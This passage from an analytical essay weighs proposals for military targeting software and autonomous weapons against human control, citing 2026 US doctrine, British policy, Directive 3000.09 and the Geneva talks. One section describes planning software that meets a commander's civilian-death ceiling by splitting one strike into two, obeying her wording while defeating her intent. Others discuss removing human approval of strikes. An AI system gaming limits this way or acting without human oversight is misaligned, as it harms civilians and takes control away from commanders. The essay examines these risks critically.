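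The term comes from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who used it differently. According to Hepworth and colleagues, that paper proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients say what care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Devitt's directives set out bounded actions that a system may take in a range of situations, rather like the table of limits above. Hepworth and colleagues would add a purpose, such as getting a convoy into port by noon, and let the machine decide which actions would help achieve it.

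Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this view with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and instructs the vehicle to notify her, with a recommendation, if a deviation would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle tries to notify the commander but is in a radio dead zone, so the message fails and it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. They present this as mission command working as it should.

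Hepworth and colleagues are surely right about an ambulance, which should not wait for a signal while the patient bleeds. But if the vehicle were a missile battery and the 5 percent were a ceiling on civilian deaths, a limit that loosens when the radio fails would be weak, and the enemy could loosen it by jamming the radio. Hepworth and colleagues do mention certified bounds on a machine's behaviour, and a weapon would need some that hold when nobody can be reached.

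The paper also rates machines against six principles of mission command. A 2020 assessment published by the Association of the United States Army gave machines a clear yes on only one, accepting risk. Hepworth and colleagues raise four more to yes, including shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and leave mutual trust at no. Much of their support for the higher ratings comes from the ambulance story, which they wrote themselves. They concede that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined a machine's side of shared understanding, which makes that yes look premature.

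### When the situation changes

Both sides of this argument draw on the American military theorist John Boyd, who described fighting as a loop of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has seen), deciding and acting. Clark and colleagues want to use complex, fast-changing forces to disrupt the enemy's orientation and software to speed up American decisions. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that machines can't do the orienting.

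Johnson argues that past data are a poor guide because war seldom repeats itself and opponents change the rules when they can. Software keeps optimising the goal it was given even as the situation changes and that goal no longer fits. People can infer the best explanation from scraps of evidence, and they sometimes notice that they don't understand what is going on. Mission command depends on these abilities, and on a trust and shared outlook that let officers leave a great deal unsaid. Johnson thinks even routine orders in a fast-moving fight call for initiative and empathy.

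Suppose the commander's ten targets threaten a convoy that is due in port at noon. At nine o'clock the convoy turns back. Her order is still in force and every strike falls within her limits, but there may no longer be any reason to kill the people at those sites. A lieutenant who heard the news would ask whether to carry on, but the software would continue unless someone had linked the order to the convoy's position. That link is easy to make for a convoy, but someone has to think of it first.

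Software can also satisfy a limit while defeating its purpose. Suppose the commander's ceiling is two expected civilian deaths per strike. One large attack on a compound, with three expected deaths, would exceed it, but two smaller strikes with 1.5 expected deaths each would comply and together be expected to kill just as many people. This can happen because the software searches trillions of plans for the highest score, and some of the best-scoring plans will follow the commander's wording but not her intent. A ceiling on total deaths would prevent this particular failure, but others would remain.

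Johnson also worries about the junior officers in charge of such systems, who would have to judge during a fight whether the software's predictions were sound and when to adjust it. Under pressure, he warns, some might change the algorithms without permission and end up working against their political leaders' aims. Clark and colleagues would split a large force into smaller cells and rely on software to let "very junior leaders with minimal staff" run them. Johnson's warning is a problem for this scheme, because a commander's limits have little effect if junior leaders can change them.

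Defenders can fairly reply that the lieutenant in these examples is calm and well informed, while real ones are often exhausted, frightened and out of contact. Johnson says only that experience, culture, emotion and luck give humans "a sporting chance" of judging well. He published in July 2022, before language models that can interpret a loosely worded order were widely used, and much of his technical argument concerns algorithms trained on fixed data for narrow tasks. Newer software might guess correctly that the convoy's retreat changes the situation, but neither the 2020 wargames nor the 2026 proposals tested whether it would.

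Hepworth and colleagues suggest building the commander's legal, ethical and doctrinal constraints into the software and having commanders train with it until they know its weaknesses. This would probably help, because an officer who has seen the software split a strike in two during an exercise will set a better ceiling next time.

Another defence is that software doesn't need judgment if it returns the decision to someone who has it. But it can do so only for changes that somebody described in advance, or for signs of trouble that it can detect. It also needs a working link, and the scheme was designed in the expectation that links would fail. Designers then have to choose what the weapons do when the link is lost. If the weapons hold fire, an enemy can disarm them by jamming, and if they carry on, no one can call them off when the convoy has turned back.

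*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* avoids the dilemma by keeping a human lieutenant. It proposes using AI to condense reports going up the chain of command and guidance going down, and it treats the gap between what commanders and subordinates know as a strength of mission command. Johnson's objection is weaker against this arrangement, but people rather than software still do the allocating.

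Advance limits work best when the commander can foresee nearly everything that might happen within them. Surprises are unlikely during two hours over open sea if the software may target only incoming missiles. They are much more likely during two hours over a town, where a soldier on the ground may know far more than the commander did when she set the limits five hours earlier.

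## The view that speed will require humans to supervise or step aside

Some officers and officials would give up human approval of individual strikes, even where limits set in advance are a poor substitute, because they expect a force that waits for approval to lose. On this view, people will have to move onto the loop, where they can veto what the software starts, or out of it altogether. Few supporters seem to welcome this change, but they think their enemies will force it on them.

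### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The most explicit official statement of this view is in the American joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, which Bloomberg reported in June in a story republished by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which would take people out of the loop.

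The word "may" makes this statement a forecast. Authorisation for weapons comes from policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, rather than from doctrine. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that directive.

The doctrine also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. An appendix adds that automation can't replace human thinking. These warnings are hard to reconcile with completely autonomous systems, which act on AI output without anyone checking it at the time. They are compatible only if humans exercise oversight beforehand by testing the systems and setting limits on them, in which case the oversight depends on the quality of those tests and limits.

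The text is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore can't check what conditions the new chapter places on full autonomy, or how much it draws on the exercises and wargames that the Joint Staff says informed the revision.

### The argument from adversary speed

The case for this view has four premises:

1. Adversaries will automate their decisions about force.
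2. Between otherwise similar forces, the side that decides more slowly will lose.
3. Human approval is the slowest step in a strike, or soon will be.
4. Losing would be worse than the mistakes that human approval would have prevented.

If all four claims are true, humans must either supervise instead of approving or step aside. The first three claims are empirical, so evidence could settle them. The fourth is a moral judgment, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

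Some evidence supports the first premise. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September that American formations must expect to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems*). Such hunting has begun in Ukraine. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* describes a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, that uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of equipment, as well as infantry. Russia may use its Lancet drones similarly, though it is unclear how much people are involved. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) cites a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in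 July. But these are single weapons that pick their own targets at the end of a flight, not evidence that Russia or anyone else has handed battle management to software.

The second premise rests mostly on theory. Simonetti and Tripodi describe a predicted "hyperwar" in which both sides' machines respond almost instantly and people have almost no part in Boyd's decision loop. Nobody has fought such a war. The faster team did better in the 2020 mosaic wargames, but people on that team still chose every plan. Its success is evidence that faster planning helps, but it is little evidence of what removing human approval would add.

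Whether the third premise is true depends on the kind of fight. Suppose a missile appears 15 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second, and will arrive in 50 seconds. The ship needs 15 seconds to confirm the track and 10 for an interceptor to reach the missile, which leaves 25 seconds for a decision. An officer who takes 20 seconds over each approval can deal with one missile, but would need 80 seconds for four arriving together.

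Now suppose the ship is attacking a launcher on land, and its missile takes twelve minutes to get there. If the commander spends two minutes on approval, dropping that step cuts the strike from fourteen minutes to twelve. Dropping it saves more time when strikes queue up, since the last of ten would wait eighteen minutes before she looked at it. But a headquarters could also shorten the queue by letting five officers approve strikes.

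Another argument for autonomy is that jamming can cut the link to a weapon, and then nobody can approve its strike, however much time there is. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the Directive argues that the war in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons necessary for this reason. This argument is probably stronger than the one from speed, because it doesn't depend on a theory about who wins a fast war. But it applies only to weapons that have lost their link, and doesn't justify removing the commander from decisions at a headquarters where the links still work.

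Jamming can also cause errors in the autonomy meant to overcome it. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian interference. According to the Financial Times, one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, perhaps because of jamming.

### Air defence as a precedent

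Supporters can point out that armed forces already let machines fire without a human approving each shot. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, describes automatic air defences that identify and respond to incoming threats faster than a human operator could. Armed forces have used them for over 20 years, and 89 countries have them, according to one estimate.

Phalanx, which Britain operates, is a ship's gun with its own radar. Once the crew switch on its automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire, but the crew can order it to stop. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, protects a much larger area with missiles. Its crew can set conditions under which it fires without their approval. The US Army's Patriot system has one mode in which operators approve each shot and another in which it fires unless they stop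 it. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but few governments want to give up the automatic modes.

These modes are acceptable largely because the crew may die if the machine waits for human approval. The targets are also objects, mostly missiles with nobody on board, and the firing is confined to an area around a ship or base that officers can watch and warn their own pilots to avoid. Identification is easier too, because an object flying straight at a warship at 300 metres a second can be recognised as a threat by its movement, whereas movement does not distinguish a parked launcher from a parked farm truck.

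A kill web that also attacks meets these conditions only in part. There is little time to act against a launcher that is about to fire, but a radar that has stood on the same hill for a month will still be there after a commander has looked at the pictures. The targets are not just objects, because launchers have crews and often people nearby. The area is bounded only if a commander sets a boundary.

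Some countries have already extended the precedent from material targets to people, though still within a bounded area. According to POST, Israel uses fixed, uncrewed guns for border defence, and South Korea has tried them out. The guns can aim and fire automatically at approaching people or vehicles. Few other countries have adopted them.

The hardest case for critics is a strike on the launcher that has just fired. The software that intercepts a missile can also work out where it came from, and the launcher may drive away within minutes. If the launcher escapes, it can fire again, so supporters can reasonably call a quick strike on it part of the defence. But a commander who waits too long to strike back may get another chance, while a crew that waits too long to intercept a missile loses its ship. If the software has the launch point wrong, the strike kills whoever is there. A kill web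 could be built to intercept automatically but require human approval before striking back, which would keep most of what the precedent supports.

Some official examples include human decisions even in defence. Britain is building a kill web called the Digital Targeting Web. In a hypothetical case that POST relays, a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for an island base and destroys some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

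### A new command and a British debate

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a planned four-star headquarters, and Project Agincourt, the one-year effort to prepare for it. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He was talking about how slowly the Pentagon buys and adapts equipment, not about the speed of adversaries. A military can buy drones quickly and still require a person to approve every strike they make.

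According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command to begin initial operations by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces at scale while "winning the cost exchange", but the mission statement doesn't specify who will approve strikes.

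The National Law Review explains that the president can probably create the command under existing law, but that its commander would need Senate confirmation and its special budget powers might need legislation. Meanwhile, on 1 October, the Army's acting secretary ordered the service to field several autonomous systems faster, by fiscal year 2028, including "autonomous fires". It is unclear how autonomous those will be.

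The project could still affect human approval through how it chooses what to buy. In a letter of 19 October, its two leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A system that waits for a person's approval will look worse than one that doesn't if performance means targets destroyed per hour or per dollar, but it may look better if testers also count strikes on the wrong target.

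In May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's adversaries "won't care" about having one. The newspaper reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Carns said his views were consistent with government policy, which since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Britain also told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. The country has since changed prime ministers, and no published policy lets AI choose targets without human involvement.

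British procurement documents put heavy emphasis on speed. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) includes the principle "Assume automation; prove trust" and asks for designs suited to "machine-speed operations", with explanations and permanent audit trails. UK Defence Journal reports another of the project's principles, that legal and ethical checks "must accelerate tempo". Some checks can do this, since software can rule out a strike near a listed hospital faster than a lawyer could. But a lawyer who asks for another look at a target will slow the process, and that delay may be her most useful contribution. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends balancing speed against such safeguards, which implies that the two can conflict.

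### When each side cites the other

The main objection to this view is that it helps bring about the threat it describes. American doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason for autonomy, and planners in Beijing or Moscow can cite American doctrine for the same purpose. Carns's remark suggests that either side could automate because it expects the other to, even without proof that the other has.

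A simple game shows how this works. Both sides face the same choice, and the numbers below rank the outcomes for one side, with higher numbers better.

| | Other side keeps approval | Other side drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep approval** | 3 | 0 |
| **Drop approval** | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores one point more by dropping human approval, whatever the other side does. Both therefore drop it and score 1 each, instead of the 3 each would have scored if both had kept it. They are no faster relative to each other than before, and people no longer check either side's strikes.

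Supporters can accept all of this and reply that it proves their point. If only one country keeps human approval, it gets 0, so recognizing the trap gives no country a reason to keep approval alone. The way out would be an agreement, which would be very hard to verify. Satellites can count launchers, but they can't show whether the software behind them waits for a person, and an operator could change that setting in seconds.

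This reply works if the numbers are right, but the 4 assumes that dropping approval gives a large advantage. If dropping it saves two minutes out of fourteen and leads to strikes on farm trucks, friendly units or an oil facility in a neutral country, then being the only side to do so might be worth 2. Each side would then do best to keep approval as long as the other does, and would have to fear only that the other will drop it. Reassuring rivals would become valuable, but a doctrine that foresees full autonomy and that rivals can't read makes this harder. The objection and the reply therefore both depend on how much time approval adds, which probably differs between missile defence and attacks on land.

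The game also leaves out the danger of unintended war. If two automated webs respond to each other within seconds, a malfunction on one side could set off a real attack by the other before anyone recognised the error. Simonetti and Tripodi also warn that faster systems could tempt leaders to bypass their staffs and start pre-emptive wars "not because they must but because they can".

Carns's compromise is to keep a person in the loop by default but build in a way to remove that person. Many governments may adopt something similar because it lets them put off the decision. But a rival who can't tell whether the person has been removed has to plan as if that had happened, so having the option creates much of the same pressure as using it. For Phalanx, "when required" means that missiles may be on their way. Carns does not specify in these remarks what it would mean for a weapon searching for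 targets on land.

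## The view that human control must cover recommendations too

Carns suggests keeping a person in the loop by default, which settles who releases the weapon. Supporters of a fourth view think much of the deciding is over by then, because the software that classifies objects and discards plans has already helped select the targets. A rule limited to weapons that fire by themselves wouldn't cover this earlier use of software.

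The war with Iran suggests how much such a rule would miss. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an officer approved each strike, none of this involved an autonomous weapon. One reviewer working all 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds per target, and ten reviewers about 14 minutes. It is unclear how many people checked the targets, or how much of the identifying the chatbot did.

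A narrow rule would also be easy to avoid. If a kill web picks six launchers and radars within the commander's limits and attacks them, it would be an autonomous weapon under most definitions. If an officer is added who presses "approve" six times in a minute, the software still picks the same targets, but the web now counts as a decision-support system, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might no longer apply to it.

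In 2024, negotiators in Geneva were discussing a draft that treated weapons needing "only nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. In its *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British advocacy group Article 36 supported this clause as a guard against loopholes. It added that states must not permit any weapon, or any "practice in the use of force", that lacks meaningful human control. A headquarters where officers approve a machine's list without looking at it would presumably be such a practice. The clause on nominal input had disappeared from the draft by December 2025.

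### What meaningful human control requires

Most campaigners want meaningful human control as the standard. They want people to understand the system, oversee it and be able to intervene, and they accept that people can exercise some control beforehand by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Governments in Geneva have preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch accepted either term in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), as long as the text bans systems that inherently lack such control.

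The *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) contains a detailed list of conditions. This negotiators' draft of 18 December 2025 applies only to autonomous weapons, so the right-hand column below illustrates what each condition might mean for software that makes recommendations.

| Condition | In the draft, for autonomous weapons | For software that recommends |
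|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Realistic tests, training and understandable interfaces | The commander knows how often the software mistakes trucks for launchers at dusk |
| Time to judge | No minimum, though states should reduce automation bias | Enough minutes per target to open the images |
| Power to intervene | A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself | A way to remove target 7 and look through the discarded plans |
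| Limits on targets | Restrictions on target types, and use only against military objects | Restrictions on what the software may nominate |
| Limits on place and duration | A defined perimeter, a limited time and a limited number of engagements | An expiry time for each recommendation, and a cap on how many one officer receives per hour |
| A fixed task | No significant change to the mission's parameters without a human | No change to the scoring weights without a human |

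The draft barely mentions the time people need to judge, because nobody has to judge anything during an attack by a weapon that acts alone. For recommendations, that time may be the most important condition. A commander with ten seconds per target could understand the software perfectly and have full power to intervene, yet still approve each recommendation without judging it.

A commander can understand the software without following its mathematics. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control. A driver has this kind of understanding of her brakes if she knows that they work badly on ice. A commander would have it if she knew when the software tends to be wrong, which somebody can find out only by testing it in conditions like hers.

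The chair asked governments whether human control can be indirect, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a civil-society record of the talks. The answer matters because if people can exercise control before the system selects a target, limits that a commander sets in advance might be enough, although the software would still determine what counts as a launcher.

### How far the supporters go

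Not all the organisations associated with this view hold it in full. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, made specific proposals about weapons in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at significant risk.

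The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but a weapon that strikes it later would kill civilians. A radar is much less likely to stop being military between selection and strike.

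These limits would be easier to check than "meaningful human control", but they would apply only to autonomous weapons. If software recommended the bus as a target and an officer approved it, neither limit would cover the strike. Outside these talks, the ICRC has argued that decision-support tools should assist human judgment, not replace it.

Human Rights Watch objected that the December draft required human control but didn't make its absence grounds for prohibiting a weapon. It also wanted negotiators to restore a requirement that the effects of these weapons be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. Like the ICRC,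 both organisations have focused their treaty demands on autonomous weapons. But WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Stop Killer Robots also reminded delegates that the central concern was the "quality and substance" of human decision-making. That concern applies equally to a commander choosing among three plans that software has recommended.

Some scholars of decision-support systems address recommendations directly, but their concerns differ. Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze, who study military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, focus mainly on how working with such software changes people's judgment, and they see possible benefits as well as risks. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, both international lawyers, start from attackers' legal duties and argue that the speed and scale of machine recommendations can make those duties hard to carry out. Better training and interfaces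 might address much of the concern about judgment, while the legal concern may require people to accept fewer recommendations.

### The Geneva drafts

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties generally decide by consensus, so a few governments can block the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations on binding rules at the treaty's 2021 review conference.

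In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the work and kept revising one draft. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 version instead called such judgement and control necessary and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure them.

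Article 36's *March GGE briefing note* (2025) pointed out that the draft's description of an autonomous weapon as "an integrated combination" could imply that all its functions sit in one physical unit. Later versions use the phrase "functionally integrated", so the parts of a kill web, such as a satellite, a program at a headquarters and a missile on a ship, could together count as one autonomous weapon, provided that no human operator intervenes when they identify, select and engage a target. Some lawyers would go further and treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

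The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026. The draft again included the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC called it a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations. But it did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

### September and November 2026

The expert group's last session began on 31 August. A machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows the chair presenting a weaker draft on 3 September. He had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, and had reworded the paragraph on predictability because some governments didn't recognise its terms as part of the law of war. Several delegations called the new draft a minimum and asked the others not to weaken it further.

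According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A kill web with an automatic mode might therefore count as an autonomous weapon even while it waits for approval. This would partly close the loophole of having an officer press a button to approve, but a program that can only make recommendations would still fall outside the definition.

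The chair also distinguished between targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets within which the system chooses. "These four launchers" would be a group that people picked, whereas the system would choose from "any launcher between the river and the coast road." His explanation doesn't settle which category applies if software proposes the four launchers and the commander accepts them without looking. Supporters of this view would deny that she determined the targets herself.

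The final talks took place behind closed doors. The Washington Post reported, according to IANS, that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the discussions. Neither government responded to its questions.

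That last requirement came closest to the view discussed here. IANS doesn't quote its wording, and the nearest equivalent in the December draft is only a human assessment of legal obligations, including the effects of the functions that identify and select targets. A duty to review every target would also have fitted poorly into a text about weapons that select targets without human intervention, since a weapon that needed such a review would hardly be autonomous. The requirement may therefore have been deleted to protect autonomous weapons rather than to free recommendations from review, but the deletion still removed a rule that could have applied to both.

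Governments adopted the report by consensus. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's definition and its statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but regretted the loss of explainability and traceability. The control requirement is also flexible. At a meeting the following week, Italy's delegate described it as control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama's delegate regretted the lack of guidance on applying it in practice. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

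By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of the 21st. Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

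The expert group has two years to produce an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding protocol remains possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. But the mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so even a strong treaty might not cover recommendations.

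### The case against new rules

Russia holds that the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It agrees that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form. Türkiye opposes using the experts' text as a step towards a binding treaty. Its delegate insisted that human judgment and control need not mean constant direct control of a weapon.

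An officer who orders a strike on a farm truck has the same duty to verify the target whether the tip came from a program, a major or an unreliable informant. If officers neglect that duty now, another treaty may not make them more careful. But the law's general rules leave designers to decide how many recommendations one officer can review in an hour and whether the software keeps the plans it discards. States also agreed on specific rules for mines and blinding lasers, although the general law of war already covered those weapons.

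Another argument is that it is too early for definitions. The American delegate said in September that governments had long been unable to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, partly because the technology was moving so fast, and India's delegate warned that it is still evolving rapidly. This argument is somewhat weaker for autonomous weapons now that governments have agreed on a description. It is much stronger for decision-support systems, which range from a chatbot that suggests targets to a spreadsheet of fuel supplies. These are harder to define than autonomous weapons, which took diplomats more than ten years, so agreement could easily take another ten.

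The most serious objection for supporters is that new rules might burden tools that protect civilians. Russia claims that autonomous weapons can make attacks less harmful, and India doesn't want regulation to stigmatise new technology. A program might compare this morning's image of target 7, a vehicle, with last week's and detect hay bales in the back. If a treaty meant to protect civilians delayed that program for a year of reviews, the driver might be killed as a result.

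The case for letting each state choose its own form of control, as Russia wants, is less clear. A government could then call ten seconds of clicking "control", and other governments would have no agreed standard to hold it to.

### Where to stop

If the rules cover every tool that influences a decision, they will cover almost everything in a headquarters. Maps and databases influence decisions about force too, sometimes fatally. The American planners behind the Belgrade embassy bombing relied on maps and databases that didn't show the embassy at its current address. No software recommended that target, and a treaty on AI recommendations wouldn't have prevented the strike.

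Limiting the rules to AI wouldn't help much. A simple formula that ranks targets by distance can push a launcher to the bottom of the list as effectively as a neural network, and plenty of AI in a headquarters only translates documents or corrects spelling.

A more useful line would separate software that only presents information from software that singles out an object to attack, or ranks and discards ways of attacking it. A map shows the roads, farms and radars in an area, and the commander has to find a target among them. Human control would then have to cover Maven's yellow boxes and the ranking of three plans, but not the weather forecast. Software that fuses tracks would still be hard to classify, because it doesn't recommend anything but its mistakes carry over into the recommendations. So would a database search for "vehicles that parked beside a launcher this week", which produces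 a list of suspects even though a person wrote the search.

The alternative is to set rules for the decision to strike, whatever tools inform it. Before each planned strike, a named person would have to review the evidence that identifies the target, with enough time to judge it and the power to refuse. This would cover the map in Belgrade as well as the chatbot in the Iran war, and it wouldn't require a definition of AI. It would also come close to duties that the law already imposes, so Russia could say that nothing new is needed. The new rules would add specific requirements, such as a minimum review time or a log that investigators could check. These would slow down a headquarters with 1,000 targets a day or force it to find more reviewers.

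Governments might still exempt software that can only warn against a strike, to avoid delaying the program that notices hay bales. That would be sensible if commanders inferred nothing from the absence of a warning. But people tend to miss what a machine doesn't flag, and a commander who sees warnings beside targets 2 and 5 may take the lack of one beside target 7 as clearance to attack.

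## Where a decision aid becomes an autonomous weapon under US policy

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 separates autonomous weapons from other weapons according to who selects the target. The directive binds the armed forces, but it is a policy rather than a statute, so the department can rewrite it. Its rule suits a missile that carries its own seeker, but it is hard to apply to software that carries no weapons and directs those of other systems.

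### Who selects the target

The latest public version of the policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if it is operator-supervised, meaning that people can step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

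Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Only the decision to select the targets must stay with a person. The permitted functions include much of what orchestration software does.

The Directive, like the chair of the Geneva talks, distinguishes a particular formation of enemy tanks from a class, such as a model of tank. Four launchers parked at a quarry would therefore count as a specific target group, but "any launcher" would not. The 2012 version used the term "specific target group" without defining it.

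The definitions may overlap because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers intend. A weapon that could choose its own targets, but whose makers intend it to wait for an operator to choose them, arguably fits both. The Directive partly addresses this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous for the purpose of senior approval.

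The word "select" is harder to interpret. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, asked whether it meant "detect" or "select", according to the Future of Life Institute. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which sounds like a decision. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Under the newer wording, software that labels target 7 a launcher and lists it for attack comes close to selecting it, even if an officer approves the strike afterwards. But the 2023 version also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets", so presumably a target remains potential until an operator confirms it.

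### The mistake about the human in the loop

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that the department maintains in the Directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe how the armed forces like to work, but the Directive doesn't require it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The phrase doesn't appear in the 2023 text either.

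Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of revising the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. According to War on the Rocks, many people inside the Pentagon had mistakenly believed that the original version prohibited autonomous weapons.

The Directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with a weapon's surroundings. This defence is reasonable, since a crew under missile attack can't deliberate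 as long as a commander choosing a building to destroy next week. But because the standard sets no minimum, it is difficult to fail, and a commander could satisfy it with a judgment made hours before the strike.

The duty also concerns design, so an interface that lets the commander open the images behind each target could comply even if she never opens them. Other clauses require anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, and require the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

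### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces field them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first approval and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and takes account of risks to bystanders, and that attacks will end within the time and area the commander intended. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or its intended targets requires a new review.

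Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
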